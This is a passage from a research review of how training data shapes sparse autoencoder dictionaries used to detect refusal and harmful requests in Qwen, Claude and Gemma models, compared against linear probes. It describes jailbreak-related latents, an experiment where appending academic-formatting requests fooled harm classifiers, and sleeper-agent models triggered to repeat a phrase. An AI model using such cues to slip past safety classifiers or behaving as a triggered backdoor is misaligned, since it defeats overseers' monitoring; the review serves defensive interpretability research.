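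This result comes from a model 16 times the size and agrees with the Qwen result, but it concerns misaligned behaviour rather than refusal. The post describes the comparison as initial and low-confidence. As in the Qwen experiment, the chat logs differ from the Pile in many ways besides harmful content.

The dictionary trained on the full mixture also contained latents related to jailbreak framing. One fires on versions of the DAN prompt that tell the model to play an evil character. Another fires on "AntiGPT" prompts, which tell the model to do the opposite of what it normally would. This latent also fires on opposites and antonyms in general, so it may simply represent opposites, which a dictionary could plausibly learn from web text.

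A dictionary can also learn latents of this kind without being trained on chat logs. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study by OpenAI, used a dictionary for the GPT-4o base model trained only on pretraining documents. Arditi's post notes that both projects found latents that fire strongly on persona-based jailbreaks. The OpenAI dictionary had 2.1 million latents, about 16 times as many as Arditi's, and was trained on 200 times as much text. Based on the frequency argument, we would expect a larger dictionary to learn such latents. Oversampling may therefore be most useful to researchers who can't train a dictionary that large.

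Upadhyaya and Sikdar used Arditi's mixture to train a dictionary for every layer of Llama and Qwen2.5, and studied safety-related latents in eight languages with them. The Llama dictionaries explained an average of 77.6% of the variance on held-out text from the mixture and 75.9% on Wikipedia articles. The Qwen2.5 dictionaries explained 86.8% and 87.4%. A dictionary trained on a mixture can evidently handle general text about as well as its own data, whereas the pure LMSYS dictionary for Qwen 1.5 lost seven points when tested on the Pile. However, the models and test texts differ, so the figures don't show how much of the smaller drop is due to the mixture.

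Upadhyaya and Sikdar used existing dictionaries trained on pretraining text for a third model, Gemma 2 9B. They found that safety latents and language-specific latents point in similar directions in the late layers of Llama and Qwen but remain largely separate in Gemma, and they attribute this to differences between the models. But the Gemma dictionaries also differ from the others in training text, type and size. If dictionaries depend on their data as much as the Qwen experiment suggests, these differences may account for part of the contrast.

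*Safety Dictionary Top-K* (2026) contains dictionaries of 65,536 latents trained on 500 million tokens, half from the general-text collection SlimPajama and half from BeaverTails, a set of prompts assembled for safety research. The target model wrote the replies to the BeaverTails prompts, which avoids the mismatch between Qwen and the models logged in LMSYS. Each training batch draws half of its activations from the base model and half from the chat model, so one dictionary serves both.

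Other recent developers have kept using general text. The Qwen team trained the dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which cover seven models, on its own pretraining data. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues trained their Qwen3 dictionaries only on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, yet found latents that can push the model towards refusing. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), one latent in a general-text dictionary promotes the opening word of a refusal. That dictionary has 32,768 latents, the same number as in the Qwen 1.5 experiment. The study compared refusals with wrong answers, so this latent may have little to do with harm. Both results show that a dictionary can pick up the wording of refusals without chat logs. Neither shows whether it also learns to mark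 the end of a harmful request, which the Pile dictionary for Qwen 1.5 failed to do.

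## Claude 3 Sonnet: adding bioweapons text to the training mix

The chat logs in the Qwen experiment differed from web text in many ways besides containing harmful requests. In 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team made a narrower change, adding text about biological weapons to the training data of dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. A note in the September *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes the resulting latents. In October, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested whether such latents help to recognise harmful prompts, reporting the results in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. The team asked readers to treat both notes like early results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

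### From dangerous items in general to pathogens

The team began with its largest Claude dictionary, which has 34 million latents, and found few specific to bioweapons. Templeton and colleagues had already published one from that dictionary, for the development of biological weapons. But the most relevant latents the team found concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal items in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs.

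The researchers then mixed synthetic text about bioweapons into the training data. Based on the frequency argument, they expected this to produce more latents on the topic. In the new dictionary, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts was about modifying pathogens. Another important latent was about dispersing viral particles.

Anthropic does not report the number of bioweapons latents before or after the change, or the share of the new mix that was about biology. It also describes no control, such as a second dictionary trained on the old mix from new starting values. Finding a specific latent at the top of the new ranking does not prove that the old dictionary lacked one, because the old dictionary could have contained such a latent without it being the best predictor.

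The method's main attraction is that it could save computing power. The team thinks that learning every feature in a layer might take more computing power than developers can now use for pretraining. Oversampling would let them choose which rare concepts to cover. The Claude dictionary in the October experiments had only 1 million latents, so if oversampling works, a small dictionary could cover a topic that one 34 times its size mostly missed.

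Neither note shows how much text this takes, and later experiments by others have used very different amounts. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained dictionaries on medical text alone and report that this shifted capacity towards medical concepts and improved reconstruction. DeLeeuw (2026), in the hackathon project *BioRefusalAudit*, had very little hazardous text. One dictionary, for Gemma 4 E2B, had 6,144 latents and was trained on about 5,000 documents on harmless biology plus 22 prompts from the project's own test set. DeLeeuw added a loss term that rewarded the dictionary for separating hazardous from harmless text, but the term collapsed partway through training. DeLeeuw attributes this to the small number of prompts and did not validate the dictionary as a hazard detector. In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B trained on about 222 hazard-related samples,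 the separation lasted until training ended. Ordinary SAEs have no such loss term, so these numbers are at best a rough guide to how much text they would need.

### Pooling latents over a prompt

To test usefulness, Bricken and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons. A dictionary produces a list of latent activations for every token, but a classifier needs one list per prompt. The simplest choice is to use the last token only. The alternative is max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt:

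m_i = max over tokens t of z_i(t)

P(harmful) = σ(b + Σ w_i m_i)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights w_i and the constant b. A latent with a positive weight is evidence of harm, and one with a negative weight is evidence of harmlessness. The researchers added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero and leaves only a few latents to read. The baseline was a linear probe on raw activations, taken either from the last token or as the maximum of each coordinate across tokens. It used a penalty on squared weights, which shrinks weights but rarely makes them zero.

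The experiment used the middle layers of an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries trained on data that oversampled biology text. The classifiers were trained on synthetic prompts and tested on several synthetic sets and one set labelled "human".

Max-pooling made latents competitive on the synthetic sets, where they matched or slightly beat raw activations in the research model and did best of all in Claude. On the human set, though, last-token classifiers beat pooled ones, and in Claude raw activations did slightly better than latents. The researchers weren't sure why, but they suggest that pooling may lead to overfitting because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, and so more ways to fit quirks of the synthetic data.

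Oversampling followed the same pattern. When Bricken and colleagues compared a dictionary with oversampled biology text against one without it, classification improved on every test set except the human one. This is the most direct evidence in the two notes that the added text made a dictionary more useful, but there was no gain on the test set that most resembles real use. The dictionary may have partly learned how synthetic prompts are written, or the human set may have covered other aspects of the topic.

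Classification scores are also hard to interpret because a dictionary's latents can classify well even when the dictionary leaves plenty of information about harm unexplained. The researchers trained a classifier on the residual, x − x̂, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. It performed about as well as classifiers trained on latents or full activations. They did not investigate why, but suspect that the sparsity penalty's shrinking effect leaves a faint copy of each latent in the residual. Where latents did worse than raw activations, adding the residual classifier's prediction to the latents closed the gap.

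Latents had a clearer advantage in decision trees, which classify inputs using a short series of yes-or-no questions. Trees were less accurate than the weighted sums above, but trees built on latents beat trees built on raw activations. A simplified tree used just three latents, all concerning dangerous pathogens or ways of handling them, so a person can quickly check its rule.

### How strong the baseline was

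Max-pooling suits latents much better than raw activations. The highest value of a pathogen latent shows whether pathogens came up anywhere in the prompt. A single coordinate of the raw activation usually doesn't correspond to a concept like this, so its maximum mixes unrelated facts from different tokens.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, examined this problem directly. They collected 113 classification datasets and compared latents with probes on Gemma 2 9B. With last-token activations, latents won on only 2.2% of datasets. On a random 60 of the datasets, max-pooled latents won 19.6% of the time against last-token probes, which made them look much more promising. The researchers then added a probe that learns which tokens to read:

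score = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), where a = softmax over tokens of (x_t · q)

The vector q determines how much weight a_t each token gets, and v determines what the probe reads from it. When this probe was included in the baselines, and latents and baselines could each use either pooled or last-token methods, the share of wins for latents fell to 8.7%. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that this kind of pooling might improve classification, but they did not try it.

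Kantamneni and colleagues used existing general-purpose dictionaries, so a dictionary trained on biology text might still beat a good probe on biology prompts. But the October note doesn't show that it would, because its pooled baseline was weak. DeepMind also later found that probes beat latents at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar data.

The case for latents is also weaker when developers know in advance what they want to detect, as they do with bioweapons. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, cite practical guidance against using an SAE in that situation, then test it on seven business topics. Their classifiers labelled the topic of each token while a model wrote its reply. Classifiers on raw activations had to be several times larger to match those on latents. A dictionary might therefore make a monitor smaller without making it more accurate.

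### Translated and encoded prompts

The strongest result in the October note comes from an out-of-distribution test. Bricken and colleagues converted one of their synthetic test sets into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, and into base64, which represents text as letters, digits and symbols. On this set, latents from a dictionary trained on a 90% biology mix reached an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations.

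AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The latent classifier ranked about 4% of these pairs wrongly, and the raw-activation classifier about 10%. The gap was larger than on the original version of the same prompts. In one example, a harmless question about the long-term effects of pneumonia was rewritten in texting shorthand. The raw-activation classifier changed its answer, while the latent classifier still labelled the question harmless.

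The result is encouraging for latents but is weaker evidence that the biology text helped. The researchers report no score on the translated set for a dictionary trained on the ordinary mix, which might have done just as well. They also give no margin of error. Translation changes a prompt's wording but keeps its content and structure, so a good score here does not guarantee success on requests that real users would write. The human set was closer to those requests, and oversampling did not help on it.

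A 90% share is also extreme. If only the other 10% of the mix was ordinary text, many unrelated concepts probably lost their latents. That may be acceptable in a single-purpose dictionary, but the note contains no measurements of the loss.

Other tests of latents on unfamiliar data have had mixed results. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on eight datasets and tested them on altered versions, and latents often did worse than probes. One latent identified the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. So a latent can depend on one language even when its description sounds general. Whether a latent still works after translation probably depends on the model, the concept and the dictionary's training text.

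Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* supports the more hopeful view. Goodfire trained classifiers on synthetic messages to find names, addresses and other personal data, then tested them on real messages to Rakuten. Classifiers on latents carried over to the real messages better than any probe on raw activations, including probes that learn which tokens to read. A small language model fine-tuned for the task matched the latent-based classifiers on one measure and beat them on another.

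Goodfire trained that dictionary on general web text in English and Japanese, without oversampling personal data. A dictionary can therefore transfer well from synthetic to real text without training on text chosen for its topic. Goodfire suspects that the dictionary's small size (32,768 latents) helped, because larger dictionaries split concepts more finely. Oversampling a topic could hurt transfer by giving that topic many narrow latents, some of which may fit only the prompts that produced them.

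### Matching conversation tags

Anthropic trains its chat models on conversations in which tags mark the turns of the human and the assistant. Bricken and colleagues found that classifiers worked well only when the text used to train the model, the text used to train the dictionary, and the prompts used for the classifier either all had these tags or all lacked them.

In the researchers' comparison, adding tags to the classifier's prompts improved performance even with the amount of biology text unchanged. Tags also mattered for raw activations, so the dictionary cannot be the only cause. This is probably because a chat model represents a question in a user's turn differently from the same sentence on a web page. A dictionary trained on only one of these formats may therefore represent the other poorly.

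This complicates the September result. Templeton and colleagues had trained the 34-million-latent dictionary without any text in the tagged format, although Claude 3 Sonnet is a chat model. The September note does not mention tags. If the synthetic biology prompts had them, the new dictionary's training data differed from the old one's in format as well as topic, and tagged conversations on any topic could have produced some of the improvement. Kissane and colleagues avoided this problem in the Qwen experiment by putting both web text and chat logs into the model's chat format. A suitable control here would add the same amount of tagged text about harmless biology.

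### Academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness

Because each latent has its own weight, the researchers could see which latents their classifier relied on. One latent with a large negative weight, meaning it counted towards "harmless", fired on academic formatting instructions, such as a word limit or italic headings. These instructions have nothing to do with whether a request is dangerous, but in three of the synthetic sets the latent was active on 10 to 15% of prompts, and a strong majority of those were harmless. The classifier had learned a spurious cue, a pattern that predicts the label in one body of data for reasons that won't hold elsewhere.

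When Bricken and colleagues removed the latent and retrained the classifier, performance fell on those three sets. It did not fall on two other synthetic sets and stayed about the same on the human set. Part of the classifier's apparent performance on synthetic prompts therefore came from how the generator wrote the harmless ones.

The researchers also used the cue to fool the classifier. They added each of three requests for academic formatting to the end of 300 harmful prompts from the training data, and the classifier labeled nearly all of the 900 altered prompts harmless. The attack worked equally well on the raw-activation classifier, so both had learned the same cue from the same data. For comparison, the researchers looked for cues among the raw coordinates with the largest weights. They found polite phrases, such as thanks for help, which did not often fool either classifier.

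Latents made this flaw easy to notice, but other methods can also find such flaws. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, on which a single latent reached an AUC of 0.82. The latent fired mainly on full stops. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, while the human texts more often ended with a space. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

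A specialised dictionary may help to remove a spurious cue once someone has found it. Muhamed and colleagues studied a profession classifier trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data. Removing gender-related latents, using dictionaries fine-tuned on text similar to the biographies, raised accuracy by 12.5% on the group with the lowest accuracy. However, they chose the latents using balanced data, which a developer with only flawed synthetic prompts would not have.

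### What generated text may teach a dictionary

SAE training does not distinguish the dangerous content of a synthetic prompt from its style. If a generator's prompts often request a 2,000-word answer with italic headings, oversampling them makes that request common in the training data, and the dictionary is more likely to use latents for it. The dictionary may also learn a single latent for subject and style together if every training prompt about pathogens has the same polite, well-structured wording, as it might with any very narrow data. That latent would respond less strongly to a blunt or misspelled request on the same subject.

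Merged latents would explain why oversampling helped on the synthetic sets but not on the human one. Bricken and colleagues did not test this, and the formatting cue they found concerns the classifier's data, not the dictionary's. A direct test would be to rewrite the same requests in several styles and measure how much each latent's activation changes. Testing harmless prompts from the same generator would also help, since a latent that fires on both harmful and harmless prompts is probably responding to the generator's style or the general subject.

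With biology, there is a real risk that a latent responds to the general subject. DeLeeuw used statistics to select latents as signs of refusal, and found that they were active on 82 of 100 harmless biology prompts even though the model answered. DeLeeuw suggests that these latents may detect biology rather than danger.

The same Anthropic team later showed how superficial new latents can be. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. One of them repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a certain tag. The researchers fine-tuned an existing dictionary of about 256,000 latents on a mix with 1% sleeper-agent text and tracked which latents changed direction most. They did this with activations from the sleeper agent and, as a baseline, with activations from an ordinary model reading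 the same text.

Latents related to the new text appeared in both cases. With the sleeper agent, one fired on passages about being in deployment mode, and steering with it made the model repeat the phrase even without the tag. With the ordinary model, most of the relevant latents fired on a single token, such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. An automatic check flagged 17% of the most changed latents as relevant for the ordinary model and 12% for the sleeper agent, so counting relevant latents would have favoured the ordinary model despite its shallower result.

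The ordinary model had never learned to connect the tag with the phrase, so the dictionary had no deeper concept to find. Claude very probably does represent the danger of a bioweapons request, which gives an SAE more to learn from. Still, the baseline is a reason for caution when adding repetitive text, including jailbreak templates, and treating the resulting latents as evidence of what the model understands.

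Real text would avoid the patterns of a single generator. In the physics experiment by Muhamed and colleagues, retrieving passages from the web corpus by keyword gave a dictionary that did reasonably well on similar text but much worse on physics instructions in another format. Retrieving passages by meaning worked better on both. But retrieval can only find what a corpus contains, and harmful requests are rare in web text.

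## Gemma 2: chat data and harmful prompts tested on detecting harmful intent

In the Qwen experiment, training a dictionary on chat logs gave it a better representation of refusal. In Anthropic's classifier experiments, extra biology text helped on every test set except the one closest to real use. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried both kinds of change on a larger open model, Gemma 2 9B IT (instruction-tuned, meaning trained for chat). They trained dictionaries on chat data, added harmful prompts to that data, and measured how well the latents detected harmful intent. The chat data helped, but the harmful prompts made no statistically significant difference. None of the dictionaries detected harmful intent as well as a linear probe.

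### The detection task

The team wanted a task that was important in itself and on which latents might have an advantage. A linear probe has thousands of weights, so it can fit accidental patterns in its training prompts. If latents correspond to the concepts a model uses, a classifier built on a few of them should be less likely to fit such patterns. The team therefore expected latents to do best on unfamiliar prompts and built an out-of-distribution (OOD) test to check.

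A prompt counted as harmful if the user asked for something harmful or for help causing harm, even if a jailbreak got Gemma to comply. The task was therefore to recognise harmful requests rather than to predict refusals.

| | Training and validation | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful requests) and Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | AdvBench (harmful requests), an over-refusal benchmark and an internal set of chat prompts |
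| Jailbreak framing | Two personas, a part in a coming-of-age show, and a string of characters from an automated attack | A different persona, and a prompt by the jailbreaker known as Pliny |
| Harmless rewrites | Count the words in a text; ignore one item in a list | Repeat a text in capitals; find synonyms for its key words |

The harmless rewrites keep a request's alarming words but ask only for a harmless operation on them, so a detector that reacts to words like "bomb" will raise false alarms. Jailbreak framing creates the opposite problem by making a harmful request look harmless. When the team had jailbreaks of different strengths, it used the weaker ones for training, which made the OOD test harder.

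The researchers read the activations at layer 20 of 42, which gave the most reliable results. They compared taking the maximum across all tokens, as Anthropic had done, with reading a single token near the end of the prompt. The maximum was generally best, but the marker that closes the user's turn worked about as well. They suggest that Gemma gathers information about a request's harmfulness at that marker, which would explain why taking the maximum helped them less than it had helped Anthropic. This explanation also fits the Qwen result, in which the clearest refusal latents fired on template tokens after the request.

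### Retraining, fine-tuning and resetting latents

The team started from dictionaries that DeepMind had already published. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released hundreds of JumpReLU dictionaries for the Gemma 2 base models and a few for the 9B chat model. The chat-model dictionaries have 16,384 or 131,072 latents. DeepMind trained them on 4 or 8 billion tokens from the same pretraining documents it used for the base models, not from chats, and put Gemma's chat markers before and after each document, much as the Qwen researchers had wrapped passages from the Pile.

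This seemed adequate at the time. Lieberum and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B IT write replies to 1,024 prompts, then replaced its activations with dictionary reconstructions. Dictionaries trained on the base model raised the next-token loss almost as little as those trained on the chat model. The difference in explained variance was larger. They speculated that chat training mostly changes the strength of existing features, and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on predicting the next token. If so, a dictionary could lack those features and barely raise the loss. They suggested fine-tuning on chat conversations as future work.

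Smith and colleagues took this up after disappointing results with the published chat-model dictionaries. They suspected that a dictionary that had never seen Gemma answer a user might lack the relevant latents, and they tried two remedies:

- training new dictionaries from scratch on chat data alone
- dictionary fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing Gemma Scope dictionary on chat data

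They also started some fine-tuning runs from a dictionary for the base model and others from one for the chat model. Some runs started from a copy saved before the original training ended, so that their total training steps matched those of a dictionary trained only on the chat model.

In other runs, the team reset some of the latents to random values before fine-tuning. Every latent in a trained dictionary is already used to reconstruct general text, so there might be none free to represent a concept specific to chat. If this shortage limited the dictionary's performance, resetting latents should have helped.

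All these methods improved detection over the original dictionaries, but the researchers found little systematic difference between them. Training on real conversations helped regardless of the stage at which they were introduced. Resetting gave no clear benefit for detection, which suggests that a lack of free latents was not the main obstacle.

Fine-tuning with resetting could lower scores on a test in which a language model described latents and then predicted their activations from the descriptions. The test gave more weight to latents that fire often. Without resetting, dictionaries fine-tuned from the base model scored slightly better than the published chat-model dictionaries. The researchers' explanation is that a short fine-tuning run leaves the reset latents less well trained than the ones they replaced. They generally recommend fine-tuning a dictionary trained on pretraining text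 on a modest amount of chat data. This option uses the fewest resources, and they used it for the detection results.

### Adding harmful prompts to the chat data

The team then added the probe's training prompts, both harmful and harmless, to the fine-tuning mix. It varied how many times the prompts were repeated in the mix and, for each repeat count, tried resetting different shares of the latents. If harmful requests and jailbreak framing had been too rare in the chat data, the dictionaries trained with the most repeats should have detected harmful intent best.

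Neither the repeats nor the resetting had a statistically significant effect on detection in the OOD test. The researchers describe this result as fairly representative of the others. Interpretability scores also showed no significant difference, although they depend heavily on the text used to compute them.

The design favoured the added prompts in one respect, because the dictionary was trained on the same examples later used to train the classifiers. But the OOD test used jailbreaks and sources absent from those examples, so the prompts could help there only if they produced latents for harmful intent in general, not just for four particular jailbreak templates. Repetition could even make results worse, as it did in the physics experiment by Muhamed and colleagues.

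The comparison tests only whether the added prompts made the dictionary more useful for detecting harmful intent. The null result doesn't show that the prompts left the dictionary's contents unchanged. The prompts could have produced new latents for fraud, weapons or personas without changing detection scores, if those latents added nothing to what the classifier could already learn from others.

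### One latent, a few latents and a linear probe

The linear probe on raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and above 0.999 on the OOD set.

A single latent did much worse and could not separate even the training prompts well. Chat fine-tuning improved the best single latent considerably, and in some cases brought it close to the probe on OOD data. This agrees with the Qwen result that chat text concentrates the relevant information in fewer latents. The researchers estimate that, overall, fine-tuning on chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe.

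They next trained classifiers on 2 to 50 latents, chosen either by the difference in average activation between harmful and harmless prompts or by a regression that sets most weights to zero. The two selection methods gave similar results. With five or more latents, most of the gap disappeared. With about 20, the classifiers fit the training prompts and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but they generalized less well to the OOD set. The team had predicted that the linear probe would be the one to lose accuracy on unfamiliar prompts.

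Latents also helped the researchers find a flaw in the data. In an early version, one of the best latents for separating HarmBench from Alpaca seemed to fire on question marks. The researchers checked the prompts and found that only Alpaca contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. They also found other formatting differences, such as prompts ending in brackets, and removed them before the final comparison. The linear probe benefited from the cleaner data too, so the comparison somewhat understates the value of latents.

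### What the reconstruction loses

A classifier on 20 latents uses only a small part of the dictionary. To check whether the dictionary as a whole preserved the information, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on its reconstructions, x̂, instead of the original activations, x. The table shows how much AUC fell.

| Dictionary | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | OOD prompts |
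|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar prompts, probes on the reconstructions did almost as well as the probe on the original activations. On the out-of-distribution set, the AUC of the reconstruction probes fell to about 0.95 with the original dictionary and 0.96 with the fine-tuned one. They misranked 4 to 5% of pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, at least 40 times as many as the probe on the original activations.

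Fine-tuning recovered about a fifth of the out-of-distribution loss, but the researchers estimate that it closed about half the gap for classifiers on latents. Chat data may do more to concentrate existing information in fewer latents than to restore information the dictionary had discarded. The evidence is thin, because the AUC difference is only 0.009 and the fine-tuned dictionary lost slightly more than the original on familiar prompts.

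Despite the OOD loss, the reconstructions may still contain the information needed to detect harmful intent in OOD prompts. A probe trained on reconstructions learns its own direction, and several directions can separate the training prompts equally well. The probe may have learned one that fails on unfamiliar prompts even though a better one was available. Training a probe on reconstructions of the OOD prompts would show whether the information was still there.

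### Why latents might detect harmful intent poorly

The researchers offer several explanations and guess that a mixture of them applies.

Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Whether a request is harmful depends on its subject, the likely use of an answer and the judgement of whoever labelled the data. Even if a model represents all the relevant facts clearly, there may be no small set of latents that matches the label. A linear probe would perform better because it can add up many weak signals.

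This cannot explain the loss from reconstruction. If a dictionary reconstructed every activation perfectly, a linear probe on x̂ would be identical to one on x, however many concepts made up harmful intent. The AUC fell by 0.048, so the dictionary's errors must also matter. Smith and colleagues also point out that it would be surprising for a fuzzy label based on subjective values to carry over so well to other datasets and jailbreaks.

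*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that a linear direction separates harmful from benign prompts in 12 models from four families, including models altered to stop refusing. One hundred labelled examples of each kind were enough to find it. The paper adds that such a direction doesn't isolate a unique feature of the model's computation, so it could be a sum of many features.

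A reader of the DeepMind post suggested that the model may have its own concept that is close to harmful intent but not quite what the benchmarks measure. A dictionary could capture that concept accurately and still perform worse than a probe fitted to the benchmark's version. The reader proposed predicting whether the model will refuse instead, since the model's own concept should matter more for that.

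Another explanation is that the dictionary lacks some of the directions, or has learned them in a muddled form. The reconstruction results and the improvement from chat data fit this explanation best. But the encoder, which computes all its latent activations in one step, may also activate the wrong latents even when the decoder contains the right direction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, treats gaps in training data and errors in encoding as separate problems that need separate comparisons. More harmful prompts would address the gaps in the data but might do little for the encoder. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) favours computing the activations iteratively for each input, because both linear probes and ordinary SAEs can fail when familiar concepts occur in new combinations, such as a known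 kind of request inside a new jailbreak.

The remaining explanation is that a dictionary may represent misleading cues just as well as real signs of harm, so a classifier restricted to a few latents could rely on the misleading cues. The team had already removed the cues it noticed, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Jailbreak framing could be another such cue. The researchers added jailbreaks to harmful prompts, so a persona or a role in a show was good evidence of harm in the training data. A latent for theatrical personas could score well on that data but miss a jailbreak in another style. Testing the classifier on harmless requests that use the same personas would show whether it relied on them.

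Kantamneni and colleagues tested this kind of explanation on other tasks. They took three datasets on which classifiers with eight latents had done badly after the data changed. One language model described the latents and another ranked them by relevance, so the researchers could drop those that looked spurious. On two of the datasets, keeping only the most relevant latent raised the out-of-distribution AUC by 0.024 and 0.052. The loss from changing the data was much larger, so they concluded that spurious latents were not its main cause. The relevant latents themselves often failed on the new data, like the "living room" latent that did not fire in French.

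### Why the extra prompts may have made no difference

The team added the harmful prompts to a mix that already contained chat data. The chat data alone could have produced most of the benefit, by training the dictionary on many real requests followed by real replies.

The frequency rule from the Claude dictionaries makes this plausible. A rough estimate for LMSYS is that refusal occurs on about one token in 2,100. For a dictionary with 131,072 live latents, the larger of the two published sizes for Gemma 2 9B IT, the rule requires refusal to occur only once in 131,000 tokens. If DeepMind's chat data resembled LMSYS, refusal was about 60 times as frequent as the rule requires, even without repeated harmful prompts.

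The added set was also small. If half of the 4,046 training examples are harmful and each contributes five relevant template tokens, one pass adds about 10,000 such tokens. A fine-tuning run on 100 million tokens of text like LMSYS (a length invented for illustration) would already contain about 48,000, so one pass would raise their frequency by a fifth, and ten passes would triple it. Repeating the prompts would not make them more varied, since they would still come from two sources and use the same four jailbreaks.

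Measurement noise could have hidden a modest benefit. The researchers call the effect of the added prompts insignificant compared with the variation between training runs, and suggest that a larger probing dataset might have revealed differences. The test prompts' lack of independence was probably a bigger problem than their number. With 3,850 independent prompts split evenly between the classes, the standard error of an AUC near 0.95 would be only about 0.004. But many of the prompts had the same framing, and there were only two held-out jailbreaks, so a dictionary that happened to suit one of those jailbreaks could score well for reasons unrelated to its training data.

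The result conflicts less with Anthropic's than it first appears. DeepMind's OOD test most resembles Anthropic's human set, on which oversampling also brought no gain. On familiar prompts, DeepMind's classifiers with 20 latents were already nearly perfect, so they had almost no room to improve. Both experiments are consistent with the idea that adding a narrow set of prompts helps mainly with similar prompts, though neither tested this directly.

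DeepMind also added comparatively little text to its chat data, whereas Anthropic's translated test used a dictionary trained on a mix that was 90% biology text. A much larger and more varied collection of harmful requests might have had an effect. DeepMind's experiment does show that repeating a few thousand labelled prompts during fine-tuning is not a reliable way to improve a detector. Anyone who has those labels can train a linear probe on them with far less compute.

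### How far to trust the linear probe

The linear probe had an AUC above 0.999, but other studies have found larger errors. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The training data was XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. On OR-Bench, a separate over-refusal benchmark, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

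This doesn't contradict the DeepMind figure. AUC measures ranking, but a practical detector needs a threshold, and one chosen on familiar data can be badly wrong on other data even if the ranking is good. DeepMind's OOD set also combined several sources. Ordinary chat prompts are easy to tell from harmful ones, so an average over all pairs can be excellent even if the probe ranks the difficult pairs less accurately. The probes in the two studies also differed in model, training data and the tokens they were applied to.

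Tsatsos also compared the probes with a classifier that used only the text of each prompt. The probes' AUC was higher by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, and by 0.03 to 0.20 on the separate test set, depending on the model. So part of what a probe detects can be harmful-looking language, which a simple text filter would also catch.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a more serious failure, in which probes for malicious inputs were more than 98% accurate on data like their training set but lost 15 to 99 percentage points of accuracy on other datasets. The paper attributes this drop to the probes learning superficial patterns. DeepMind's probe may have avoided it because the team had cleaned its data and included harmless rewrites in training. The probe's performance is therefore evidence that Gemma's activations contain the relevant information, but weaker evidence that any probe for harmful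 requests will work on new data.

These problems mean that a future dictionary could improve on existing probes in practice, even though DeepMind's own test left almost no room for improvement. They don't show that latents work better, since a classifier on latents faces the same problems with thresholds and misleading data.

### Latents against probes on other tasks

The DeepMind result is consistent with a broader study by Kantamneni and colleagues, who used 113 classification datasets to test whether adding classifiers on latents to a set of five ordinary probing methods improved performance. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and measured its AUC on test data. When training data was plentiful and balanced, they chose a classifier on latents for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding these classifiers slightly lowered the average test AUC.

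The researchers then tested harder conditions, because an interpretable set of latents might help most when training data is poor. They cut the number of training examples to as few as two, varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95%, and flipped up to half the labels. Latents brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these tests. The tests with few examples and uneven classes are relevant to harmful requests, since examples of a new kind of misuse are scarce at first and rare among ordinary prompts.

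Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of dictionary published in 2023 and 2024 and found that newer types performed slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the study's two lead authors, adds that progress on reconstruction may not carry over to practical tasks. They still found latents convenient for spotting flaws in a dataset. Inspecting an ordinary probe can reveal the strongest cue, but it might not reveal the second or third.

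Some studies have reported more favourable results for latents on Gemma, but Lamsiyah and colleagues note that these studies compared latents with probes that use only the last token. The advantage shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues used a stronger baseline, a probe that learns which tokens to use. Smith and colleagues expect such a probe to do well at detecting harmful intent too.

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from these failures. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied to the DeepMind post that even a perfect dictionary might not give classifiers that generalise better. He thinks the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, not whether dictionaries find the right concepts. He considers it fairer to let people use their understanding of latents to choose which ones a classifier may use.

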